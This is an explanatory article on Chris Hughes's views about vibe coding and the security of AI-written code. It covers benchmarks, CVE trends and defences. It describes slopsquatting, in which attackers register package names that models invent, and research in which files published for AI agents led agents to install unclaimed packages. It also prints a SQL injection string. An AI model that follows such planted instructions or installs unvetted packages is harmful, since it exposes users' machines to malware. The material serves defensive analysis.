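# Chris Hughes on AI-generated code, vibe coding and secure-by-design software

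## Who is Chris Hughes, and why does vibe coding worry him?

Chris Hughes is an American cybersecurity practitioner who writes Resilient Cyber, a newsletter and podcast about software security. He has worked in cybersecurity for more than twenty years, at the US Department of Defense, elsewhere in the federal government and in private companies, according to Zenity's *Chris Hughes* page. He co-founded Aquia, a security firm with government clients, and has been a fellow at CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity. His books include *Effective Vulnerability Management*, on how organisations find, rank and fix vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. He approaches AI-written code from his background in vulnerability management, and much of what he writes about it concerns who will fix it.

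Hughes also earns his living from the problem he describes. He is Vice President of Security Strategy at Zenity, which sells security and governance for AI agents. Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million funding round in August. In 2025 he was Chief Security Advisor at Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-assisted development. One of the two essays that set out his case ends with a demonstration of an Endor Labs product. He discloses both posts and is open about the market, writing in 2026 that an organisation that runs AI coding tools without controls is "a future buyer of these capabilities". His commercial interest is a reason to check who produced the numbers he quotes, since several come from companies that sell a remedy, but it does not make him wrong.

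### What counts as vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a post in early 2025. It means making software by describing it to an AI model in plain language and accepting the code with little or no review. Using an AI coding assistant, a tool that suggests or writes code on request, is not always vibe coding. A developer who asks for a login page, reads and tests the result, and rewrites the part that handles passwords is not vibe coding, but someone who puts the same page online after only seeing that it loads is. The model may have written identical code for both of them, but only the developer was in a position to notice a mistake. Lawfare makes the same distinction, saying that vibe coders do not deal with the code directly and so cannot judge its quality, let alone vouch for it.

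How common vibe coding is depends on how it is defined. Hughes repeats a claim by the start-up investor Y Combinator that a quarter of the companies in its early-2025 intake had codebases written almost entirely by AI. The figure doesn't show how many founders read that code.

### The argument of 2025

Hughes made his case in *Vibe Coding Conundrums*, an essay published in Resilient Cyber on March 20, 2025, and in a follow-up there later that year, *Security's AI-Driven Dilemma*. He begins by arguing that companies reward developers for speed because it brings revenue and holds off competitors. He writes that it is "naive at best" to expect people under that pressure to stop and work out how generated code functions. The pressure is much older than AI, but vibe coding lets developers produce a program without understanding any of it, which they couldn't do when they wrote the code by hand.

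Hughes also worries about the code that the models learn from. AI companies train them on large amounts of open-source software, which developers publish for others to reuse, rather than on a library of code known to be secure. Hughes doubts that the industry could even define such a library. Much open-source code contains known vulnerabilities, some with no patch available, and many components are years out of date. Hughes expects vibe-coded software to have the same problems. He does not think commercial software is any better, since 97% of codebases contain open-source code.

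This is probably the weakest step in the argument. A model trained on many flawed programs has also been trained on many corrections, and its output also depends on later training and on the request. Only measurements of the output can settle the question, and the ones Hughes cites differ widely in their results.

Hughes points to surveys in which developers overestimate the security of AI-written code and often accept it without checking. He also repeats a common complaint among practitioners that junior developers who rely on these tools never learn how the code they ship works. Vibe coders with no training are in an even worse position because they lack the knowledge to check the code at all.

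This leads Hughes to what he calls the "AI Feedback Loop", in which developers publish code that a model wrote, AI companies collect it as training data, and the next model learns its predecessor's mistakes. He gives no measurement of the loop, and it would do the damage he fears only if companies neither filtered out the bad code nor corrected for it later in training. It is therefore better read as a risk than as an observed trend.

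The last step in Hughes's argument is the best grounded in his own trade. Security teams were already falling behind before AI coding, so any extra flaws it produces will add to a growing backlog. He reports that more than half of organisations fix only about 10% of the vulnerabilities they encounter. Large companies have backlogs in the hundreds of thousands, and developers can outnumber security staff by a hundred to one. He partly blames his own profession, which added noisy scanning tools to the development process and sent developers long lists of findings with little context, which they learned to work around.

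Hughes discusses the benefits of AI coding in some detail and does not oppose it. He calls vibe coding an "incredible" path for people with no programming background to build software, and many experienced developers say they get more done. One model can also review another's code, suggest fixes, and search for vulnerabilities on a scale that human reviewers never managed. He is warier of letting AI apply its fixes automatically, because a hallucinated fix can break a system that customers depend on. The March essay ends with several open questions, and Hughes concedes there that much "remains to be seen".

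### The arithmetic of a backlog

Underneath the five steps lies what Hughes calls "basic math": historically, more code has meant more vulnerabilities. He does not write out the sum, but it is short:

new flaws = volume of code × flaws per unit of code

Hughes quotes estimates that AI tools raise delivery speed and code output by 35% to 50%. To keep the number of new flaws the same, the flaw rate must fall by about 26% if output rises by 35%, and by a third if it rises by 50%. So a model that writes code as safe as a person's, or even code with a 20% lower flaw rate, will still leave its users with more flaws.

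The effect on a backlog is larger than one might expect from the 50%. Suppose a team faces 1,000 new flaws a year and fixes 100 of them, in line with the 10% above.

| Situation | New flaws | Fixed | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Output up 50%, same fixing capacity | 1,500 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Output up 50%, fixing capacity up 50% | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |
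| Output up 50%, flaw rate down a third | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Giving the team the same 50% boost as the developers barely helps. To hold yearly growth at 900 through fixes alone, the team would have to repair 600 flaws, six times as many as before. Small changes in the flaw rate have far more effect than small changes in fixing capacity, which is a fair argument for building security in early. The model is crude because it treats all code alike and leaves out the flaws that disappear when someone deletes old code.

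### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

It also treats all flaws alike, though most never hurt anyone. A public catalogue lists known vulnerabilities in particular products as entries called CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, more than twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited only 1,363 of the 2026 CVEs, or about 1.4%, and that share has held steady.

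Put that share into the table. Of 1,000 new flaws, attackers would use about 14; of 1,500, about 21. A team that can fix 100 flaws a year could deal with every one of them, provided it knew which they were. (Flaws in a company's own code may fare differently from flaws in widely sold products, so the 1.4% is only a rough guide.)

The surge in CVEs also doesn't show that AI writes bad code. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people hunting for bugs with AI. Some of the bugs they find are old, and Mozilla's AI system found flaws that had been in Firefox for more than fifteen years. A flaw in a vibe-coded program that one company runs for itself will normally never receive a CVE, so the catalogue misses much of what vibe coders make. In 2025 Hughes cited the growth in CVEs, then about 48% a year, as background to his case, although he listed better discovery among the causes.

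Even if the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays the same, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, while monthly disclosures climbed from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, so their totals can't be compared directly, but both are rising. Attackers have also become quicker. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In one case Greig describes, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

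So far, AI seems to have helped the people who find vulnerabilities more than the attackers who exploit them. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that VulnCheck's research found just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities had been exploited.

Hughes has accepted much of the objection. When FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs, he called it "a volume problem, not an exploitation crisis" in the Resilient Cyber newsletter of June 25. He noted that CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities had not grown much, and that organisations that rank flaws by risk could cope without hiring in proportion. Three days later he released a podcast episode titled *Why 70,000 CVE's is Less Scary Than It Sounds*. Resilient Cyber's *Archive* summarises it as saying that the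 count is exploding while exploitable risk stays flat. His guest, the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin, gives the explanation in that episode.

The two June judgements have held up only in part. By September, the year's count of new CVEs had passed the full-year forecast, and by Google's count the number of exploited flaws did not stay flat. The advice to rank flaws by risk holds up better, but it somewhat weakens his 2025 argument. If a team can stay safe by fixing the right flaws, the size of its backlog reflects its workload much more than its danger.

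### From flawed code to too much code

By May 2026 Hughes had changed his position. In *Coding Agents, Competitive Dynamics and Cybersecurity*, published in Resilient Cyber on May 18, he writes that the volume of code has grown by an order of magnitude while the capacity to review and repair it has not. For him this gap is now the security question, not whether AI code contains more or fewer vulnerabilities than human code. This position is stronger than his 2025 one because it holds even if models come to write safer code than people do.

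The argument relies heavily on one figure. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, was on pace for 14 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2026, fourteen times the year before. If code volume had really grown fourteenfold, the flaw rate would have to fall by 93% to keep the number of flaws constant. But a commit can be one line or ten thousand, and plenty of what people save on GitHub is experiments or homework. Hughes speaks of code "entering production", meaning software in live use, and we can't tell from a count of commits how much code reaches that stage.

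He also wrote that coding agents, AI tools that write code and also run commands and install software by themselves, were "currently doing nothing to improve the remediation side". Evidence he published himself about five weeks later shows that this was too strong. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with its usual 20 or so a month, using a system that included an agent for writing and checking patches. Few projects have Mozilla's resources, though. Cornelißen reports that since October 26 the maintainers of curl, a small and very widely used open-source tool for transferring data, have taken reports of low and medium severity only in public, partly so that more people can help with the large number of submissions.

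Hughes also worries about what AI agents do on the developer's machine. An agent inherits its user's permissions by default, so it can read files and passwords, run programs and change the shared code. He cites research by the security firm UpGuard, which found that one in five developers gave AI coding tools unrestricted access to their workstation, and almost 20% let the tool save changes to a project's main code without human review. The developers in that second group are professionals working much as vibe coders do, and Zenity hopes to sell to their employers.

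Hughes thought he saw the consequences of vibe coding in two years of data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. "The vibe coding bill is coming due", he wrote in the Resilient Cyber newsletter of June 18. Production incidents per code change had tripled, and bugs per developer had risen 54%. The amount of code going live without any review was up 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long.

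Those figures fit his newer argument better than his older one, at least in part. Developers in the same data completed 66% more epics, the large units into which teams divide planned work. Bugs per epic therefore fell by about 7% (1.54 divided by 1.66 is 0.93), which suggests that developers produced more code with roughly the same rate of flaws. But the tripling of incidents suggests that each change had become riskier. The data also cover bugs and incidents of every kind, most of which may have nothing to do with security.

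## How often is AI-generated code insecure?

Hughes took his main answer from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws. In July 2025 Veracode reported that more than 100 language models had introduced a known type of vulnerability in 45% of short coding tasks. Hughes discussed the study the following month in "Fast and Flawed", an essay in Resilient Cyber. He accepted that models were getting better at writing code that works, but said their code was not getting safer and that larger or newer models "don't necessarily mean better, from a security lens". Later evidence supports his claim about larger models, but the evidence on newer models has become mixed.

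### How Veracode tested the models

For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), Veracode wrote 80 tasks, each a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do. The tasks cover four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four CWEs, which are categories in the standard list of software weaknesses. Each pairing of language and weakness has five tasks. The instructions don't mention security. Veracode checked the completed functions with its own static analysis tool, which looks for flaws in code without running it.

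One task contains a Python function that looks up a user in a database. The model has to fetch the row whose ID matches the one someone typed in, and it can do so in two ways:

```python
# Unsafe: the input becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Safe: the database receives the input separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
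```

Both versions return the right row for an ordinary ID. But if an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1`, the unsafe version selects every row where the ID is empty or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the attacker gets the whole table. The safe version searches for a user whose ID is that exact string and finds none. This attack is called SQL injection, and a developer who tests the function only with ordinary IDs will never notice the difference between the two versions.

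Models now do fairly well on two of the four weaknesses tested in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, with pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for the choice of cryptographic algorithm. They do much worse on the other two. The pass rate is 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records.

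The headline failure rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Veracode would have reported a failure rate of about 15% if it had tested only databases and cryptography, and more than 85% if it had tested only the other two weaknesses. Neither figure would measure how many flaws a typical program contains, since most code in most programs has nothing to do with any of the four weaknesses.

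The tasks with the worst results are also somewhat unfair. To prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know which variables hold text from outside the program and clean that text before displaying it. Veracode gave the models one function at a time and concedes that they couldn't tell which variables these were. A cautious programmer would clean the text anyway, but many competent ones might not.

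Veracode also checked only that the code compiled, not that it did what the comment asked, so a model could in theory pass by leaving out the dangerous step. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found that this almost never happened.

### The other figures Hughes cites

In the same essay, Hughes cites a test that avoids several of these problems. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete server applications, which store a web service's data and answer requests. They combined 28 scenarios with 14 popular software frameworks to make 392 tasks. For each scenario, they wrote tests of whether the application works, and security experts designed attacks on it. Some send malicious requests to the running program, and others search its files for unprotected passwords. A successful attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner's warning.

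Hughes correctly quotes two results from BaxBench. Even the best model produced incorrect or insecure solutions 62% of the time, and across all models about half of the correct solutions were insecure. The 62% includes programs that don't work, so it isn't a rate of insecurity. A developer will usually notice a broken program and fix it or throw it away. The second figure is the relevant one for Hughes's argument because it covers working programs, which people would put online.

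He also mentions studies in which 40% to 74% of AI-written code was vulnerable. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) summarises early work that matches most of that range. A 2021 study of GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used AI coding assistants, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs. A 2022 study of 130 samples found vulnerability rates of 73% for Copilot and 68% for another model, InCoder. These models are now old, and the researchers generally chose tasks in which a mistake was likely.

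Hughes has also quoted a lower figure of 29.6%, which probably comes from a study by Fu and colleagues that Ji and colleagues also describe. Fu's team collected 452 Copilot-written snippets from public projects and found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript ones. If about three-fifths of the sample was Python, the combined rate would be 29.6%. This study is closer to ordinary practice than the others because its code comes from real projects rather than tasks designed to invite security mistakes. However, it covers only two languages and one tool, and attackers cannot always reach a weakness in a snippet.

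None of this shows how much harm the code has done. In an earlier column for Cloud Wars, Hughes hoped that incident data would settle the matter within 12 to 24 months, and admitted that nobody had it yet. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since begun to collect some. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, their Vibe Security Radar has scanned more than 43,000 security advisories for vulnerabilities that trace back to AI tools. (That is the number of advisories they searched, not the number of AI-written flaws they found.)

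### Are newer models safer?

The first serious exception to Hughes's claim came within two months. When Veracode repeated its test in October 2025, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% and GPT-5 scored 70%, both records. Most other new models scored between 50% and 59%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%, slightly below its predecessor. The two record scores came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The version of GPT-5 without that step scored 52%.

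The improvement did not continue. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were within the margin of error of GPT-4.1's score a year earlier. By the summer, the best new model, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, a little below the previous year's leader. Veracode put the overall average at 56%, compared with 55% in the first study.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) shows that that average covers every model since the programme began, which makes it a poor measure of progress. If a hundred older models averaged 55%, eleven new ones averaging 70% would raise the overall figure by only a point and a half. But the new models averaged well below 70%. Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026) gives 62% for the two runners-up, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. Whatever the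 remaining two scored, the group's average must lie between about 54% and 58%, so progress has stalled, at least on these 80 tasks.

Hughes's point about size has held up better still. Large models average 53% and small ones 51%, and GPT-5 Mini beat the full GPT-5. Models built specially for coding do no better than general ones. (Every size group falls below the overall 56%, so the comparison must leave out some of the better models, perhaps because their makers don't publish their size.)

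*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a harder test of newer models. The researchers collected 186 features from open-source Python projects, each of which a human developer had once written with a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed each feature, asked a coding agent to write it again inside the full project, and tested whether the new code worked and whether the old vulnerability had come back. The most successful agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was also secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

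Endor Labs, the security company that Hughes advised in 2025, now runs an extended version of this test on new models. It deducts points when an agent has found or remembered the original fix instead of working one out. The figures below combine Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) with later results from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). All are for Anthropic models in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

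| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

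The table matches Hughes's description up to Opus 4.6. The models got much better at finishing the work, but the share of their working solutions that was secure hardly changed. That share then tripled between Opus 4.6, which Endor Labs tested in March 2026, and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released that September. This is the best evidence against his claim, and it comes from Endor Labs, which had little to gain from reporting an improvement. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still contained the vulnerability.

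Other recent results are less encouraging. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks ranged from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project, and the instructions never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of them.

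One of their cases shows how a capable agent can miss a security flaw. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, had to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded archives. It read eleven related files, wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the uploaded files with a standard function that lets a file's contents determine which objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same function.

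The agents did best on tasks where the defence is part of ordinary careful programming, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it. About 34% of their attempts at those tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 0.7% when the task depended on identifying which information to keep private. Wu and colleagues argue that the models write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, rather than by reasoning about potential attackers. That fits Veracode's results, where models usually avoid a dangerous query but seldom trace where a piece of text came from.

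### The missing human baseline

Hughes's argument about growing backlogs depends on whether AI has raised or lowered the number of flaws per line of code. These benchmarks don't measure that change because none of them includes results from human programmers on the same tasks. If professionals failed half of Veracode's tasks, a 44% failure rate would be a small improvement.

Zhao's team tested agents on real projects but included a feature only if a human developer had already written it insecurely, so the human score on their test is zero. That score doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 was a safer programmer than the people it replaced, because the researchers left out every feature that people got right the first time. This selection also makes the agents look worse than they would on ordinary work. Wu's team went further and favoured the hardest of the public vulnerabilities that suited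 their method. A score of 25% on such tasks does not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure.

Commercial interest probably distorts the figures less than the choice of tasks does. Veracode does sell scanners, used one to judge the results, and ends its announcements by recommending its own products. It also chose weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately, so that nobody would need to review the results by hand. Some of Wu's co-authors work at Alibaba, which makes one of the six models in their test, although that model finished in the middle. But university researchers with no scanner to sell, such as Zhao's team, have reported results at least as bad.

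### Asking for secure code

Models often write more secure code when asked to. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point. The extra sentence barely reduced the share of tasks with working code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of working solutions that were vulnerable fell from about 72% to 47%.

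In 2025 Zhao and colleagues got much smaller gains from security instructions. Their standard instructions already contained a general reminder about security. When they also told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the rate of code that both worked and was secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead asked it to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the rate reached 14.5%, but the share of tasks it completed fell by 7 percentage points. The agent listed about seven types of weakness per task and still often missed the right one. BaxBench found a similar trade-off, in which security requirements made it harder for models to produce working code.

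Zhao's team ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The 2026 models seem able to write much more secure code than they do without a reminder. This may also explain why Veracode's scores stayed flat while Endor Labs' scores rose, since Veracode never mentions security and Endor Labs tells every agent to follow security best practices. The two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

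Veracode acknowledges that different instructions might have produced safer code. Hughes agrees, but says most developers don't ask for security, just as they haven't prioritized it in the past. He offers no survey to support this, and Veracode presents the same view only as a belief about how programmers work. The claim is still very plausible, especially for vibe coders, who may not know to ask for security.

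The reply is weaker than it seems, however, because the request for secure code doesn't have to come from the developer. Coding assistants often attach standing instructions to everything a user types, and their makers could include a sentence about security. Wu's team left each agent's default instructions in place, and adding a one-sentence security reminder still made a large difference for three of the four models. So when a developer doesn't ask for secure code, the toolmaker is partly responsible. Asking also wouldn't be enough, because even GPT-5.6 Sol with the reminder failed to produce a working and secure solution for more than half of the tasks.

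### Do developers trust the code too much?

Ji and colleagues share Hughes's worry that developers "inherently trust" AI output. But in surveys, developers report little trust in it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 people in 2025. According to the technology firm Kapernikov, 84% used AI tools but only 29% trusted the output, down from 40% in 2024.

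People can distrust code and still publish it. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* reports that in a survey by Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, 75% of firms admitted that they sometimes or frequently release code they know is vulnerable. Hughes's explanation from March 2025, that companies reward speed, fits these answers better than his claim about trust, because the firms knew about the risk. His explanation about speed also suggests that warning developers about AI code will achieve little, because most of them are already suspicious of it.

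## How do invented packages become attacks, and what defences does Hughes propose?

The tests above check for mistakes in code that a model writes itself. Most programs also rely on packages, which are ready-made software that developers download from a public registry and build into their own. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can exploit the mistake.

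Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a program that reads invoices. The model writes code that relies on a plausible-sounding invoice package and adds the command to install it. No such package exists, so the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But models often invent the same name repeatedly. An attacker who asks similar questions can collect the invented names, register one and upload malicious code under it. From then on the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion.

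An attacker can upload a package under an invented name without breaking into anything. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can upload to PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Collecting invented names on the scale of Churilov's study would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

This attack is called slopsquatting, a combination of "AI slop" and "typosquatting" (Cimpanu, 2025, *AI slopsquatting... it's coming!*). In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the real name. Registries can fight that by comparing names, and the security company Aikido says npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones.

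That rule would miss most invented names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) found that only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, while nearly half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Names that several models invent look more like typing errors. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented, and 54 of them were one character away from a registered package.

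### How often do models invent packages?

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming questions, half taken from Stack Overflow and half written by a model from descriptions of popular packages. They collected 576,000 code samples, asked each model which packages its code needed, and checked the answers against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 19.7% did not exist.

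That average mostly reflects open models, which anyone can download and run, because they made up 13 of the 16 models. The open models invented 21.7% of their packages, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI.

An attacker cares less about how often models invent packages than about whether the same name will come up again. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by running the same prompt twice.

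All of those models are now old. In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed near the top of the market. But the best rate has hardly moved since GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study. (Newer models have since overtaken all five, and the questions have been public since January 2025, so some models may have trained on them.)

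People who run small models on their own computers still face the old rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python packages. Mistakenly counting modules that come with Python would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov made a similar mistake in earlier versions of the paper, and correcting it and several others lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Figures from less careful studies may well be too high.

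*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models invent fewer packages and mostly make one-off mistakes, which are of little use to an attacker. But in Churilov's data, the 104 shared names account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363), though they are under 5% of the distinct names the five models invented. An attacker who registered the right few dozen names could therefore reach users of every model in the test. For the same reason, registries could remove much of the risk by blocking about a hundred names. PyPI's rules already excluded more than half of the Python names on an earlier version of the list.

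Coding agents should do better because they can look up a package before installing it, but there is less evidence about them. Hughes only relays other people's findings on what he calls "phantom dependencies". In a 2025 Resilient Cyber essay, he reports a test in which the coding tool Cursor had "package hallucination rates" of 15.5% to 33.7%.

Those rates probably measure nonexistent versions rather than invented package names. The test comes from Endor Labs, and *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) describes its result as 34% of recommended *versions* not existing. If a model recommends version 9 of a real package that has only reached version 3, the installation fails, but an attacker can't exploit the error by registering a name, because only the package's owners can publish version 9. The figure therefore can't be compared with Churilov's 4% or 5%. But agents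 also invent names. The security company TrendAI watched an advanced agent make up a plausible package, and the program crashed moments later because the package didn't exist.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Many of the known cases are harmless demonstrations. Spracklen and colleagues describe an early one, in which a researcher published a package under an invented name and other people downloaded it and built it into their software. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found the name of an invented npm package in 237 code repositories. According to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, it had spread through AI-generated "skills", which are sets of instructions for agents. Agents were still trying to install the package every day when Eriksen registered the name, which anyone could have taken until then. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*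 (Kovacs, 2026) reports another demonstration, in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, according to Loupia (2026) in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. The packages install one program that steals data and another that gives the attacker remote control. Their names sound like ones a model might invent, but this doesn't prove that the attackers took them from a model or that a model recommended the packages to anyone.

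Churilov's follow-up found that by November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models invented in April, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the files in 22 of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The list of shared names had been public by accident for six months, yet people registered those names no faster than the unpublished ones. This is only slightly reassuring, because Churilov counted just 20 downloads of the archive that held the list.

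The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the test. npm now holds 13 of those names, so an attacker can't simply register them again.

An agent can also get an unclaimed package name from a document instead of inventing it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes research from August 2026 into files that websites publish for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to package names that nobody had claimed, and agents installed what the researchers published under those names.

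So far, slopsquatting looks like a small part of the danger from packages. The biggest attacks of 2026 used real packages. In a 2026 Resilient Cyber essay, Hughes says attackers compromised five major open-source projects between March 19 and March 31. One was Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Models that don't invent package names wouldn't have helped there, because the developers had the right name.

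### What would stop the invoice package?

Hughes sets out his defences in *Security's AI-Driven Dilemma*, the 2025 essay in Resilient Cyber. He wants companies to govern which models and coding assistants developers may use, which code goes into products, and which outside tools and data sources connect to the AI. He also wants security checks inside the developer's editor, and AI agents that review code. He proposed these defences with vulnerabilities in mind, but the invoice package is a useful test of them if we assume that an attacker has already registered its name.

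Rules about which models a company uses would lower the odds of its developers being offered invented packages. A company that moved from small open models to any of Churilov's five could expect to avoid most of these suggestions. Choosing the best of those five over the worst would cut the rate by only about 28%, and every model in the test still invented hundreds of names.

Rules about code could block the invoice package completely, whether or not it exists, if they allowed only packages on an approved list, because it isn't on the list. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt, because someone has to keep checking and updating them, and developers will ask for packages that haven't been added yet.

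Hughes proposes a more flexible approach, which judges code by whether attackers already exploit a flaw in it, how likely they are to start, whether the program ever reaches the flawed part, and what the business uses the system for. This is a sensible way to rank a backlog, but it would probably let the invoice package through, because a new malicious package has no published flaws to rank. Common auditing tools such as npm audit and Snyk have the same weakness, according to *VibeGuard* (2026), because they look up known CVEs and don't inspect the package itself. A company could also consider the package's age and number of downloads, although an attacker can wait and can inflate the download count.

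The rules about connections are more promising. Hughes is mainly concerned here with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. But a registry is also an outside source, and a company can make its agents install only from an internal copy that holds vetted packages. The agent may still request the invoice package, but it won't find it. In his 2026 essay, Hughes similarly tells companies to use verified sources "rather than pulling whatever an AI agent recommends from a public registry". The essay promotes Chainguard, a company that sells such a source, but the advice is good and would also help against some hijacked versions of real packages.

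Checks in the editor are the hardest to judge because their value depends on what they check. The most common advice is to make sure that a package exists before installing it, but the invoice package would pass that check. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives a real example of the problem. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, but a model may suggest `tabula`, which also exists but is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Schipper also looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found a package on PyPI under each one.

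Hughes's proposed check may also come too late to stop malicious packages. He wants the editor to catch flaws before developers commit their code, which is early enough for an ordinary vulnerability because it does no harm until the program is in use. But the packages in Loupia's report infect a computer as soon as a program loads them, which could be hours before the commit. To stop them, the check has to run before developers install the package.

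Editor tools can also help by suggesting safe packages. Plate and Compagna report that agents with such tools chose dependencies three times as safely. They also say that only one in five recommended versions was safe. If that was the starting point, a threefold improvement would still leave about two in five unsafe. Hughes's own example of a good tool is a product of Endor Labs, which he advised at the time.

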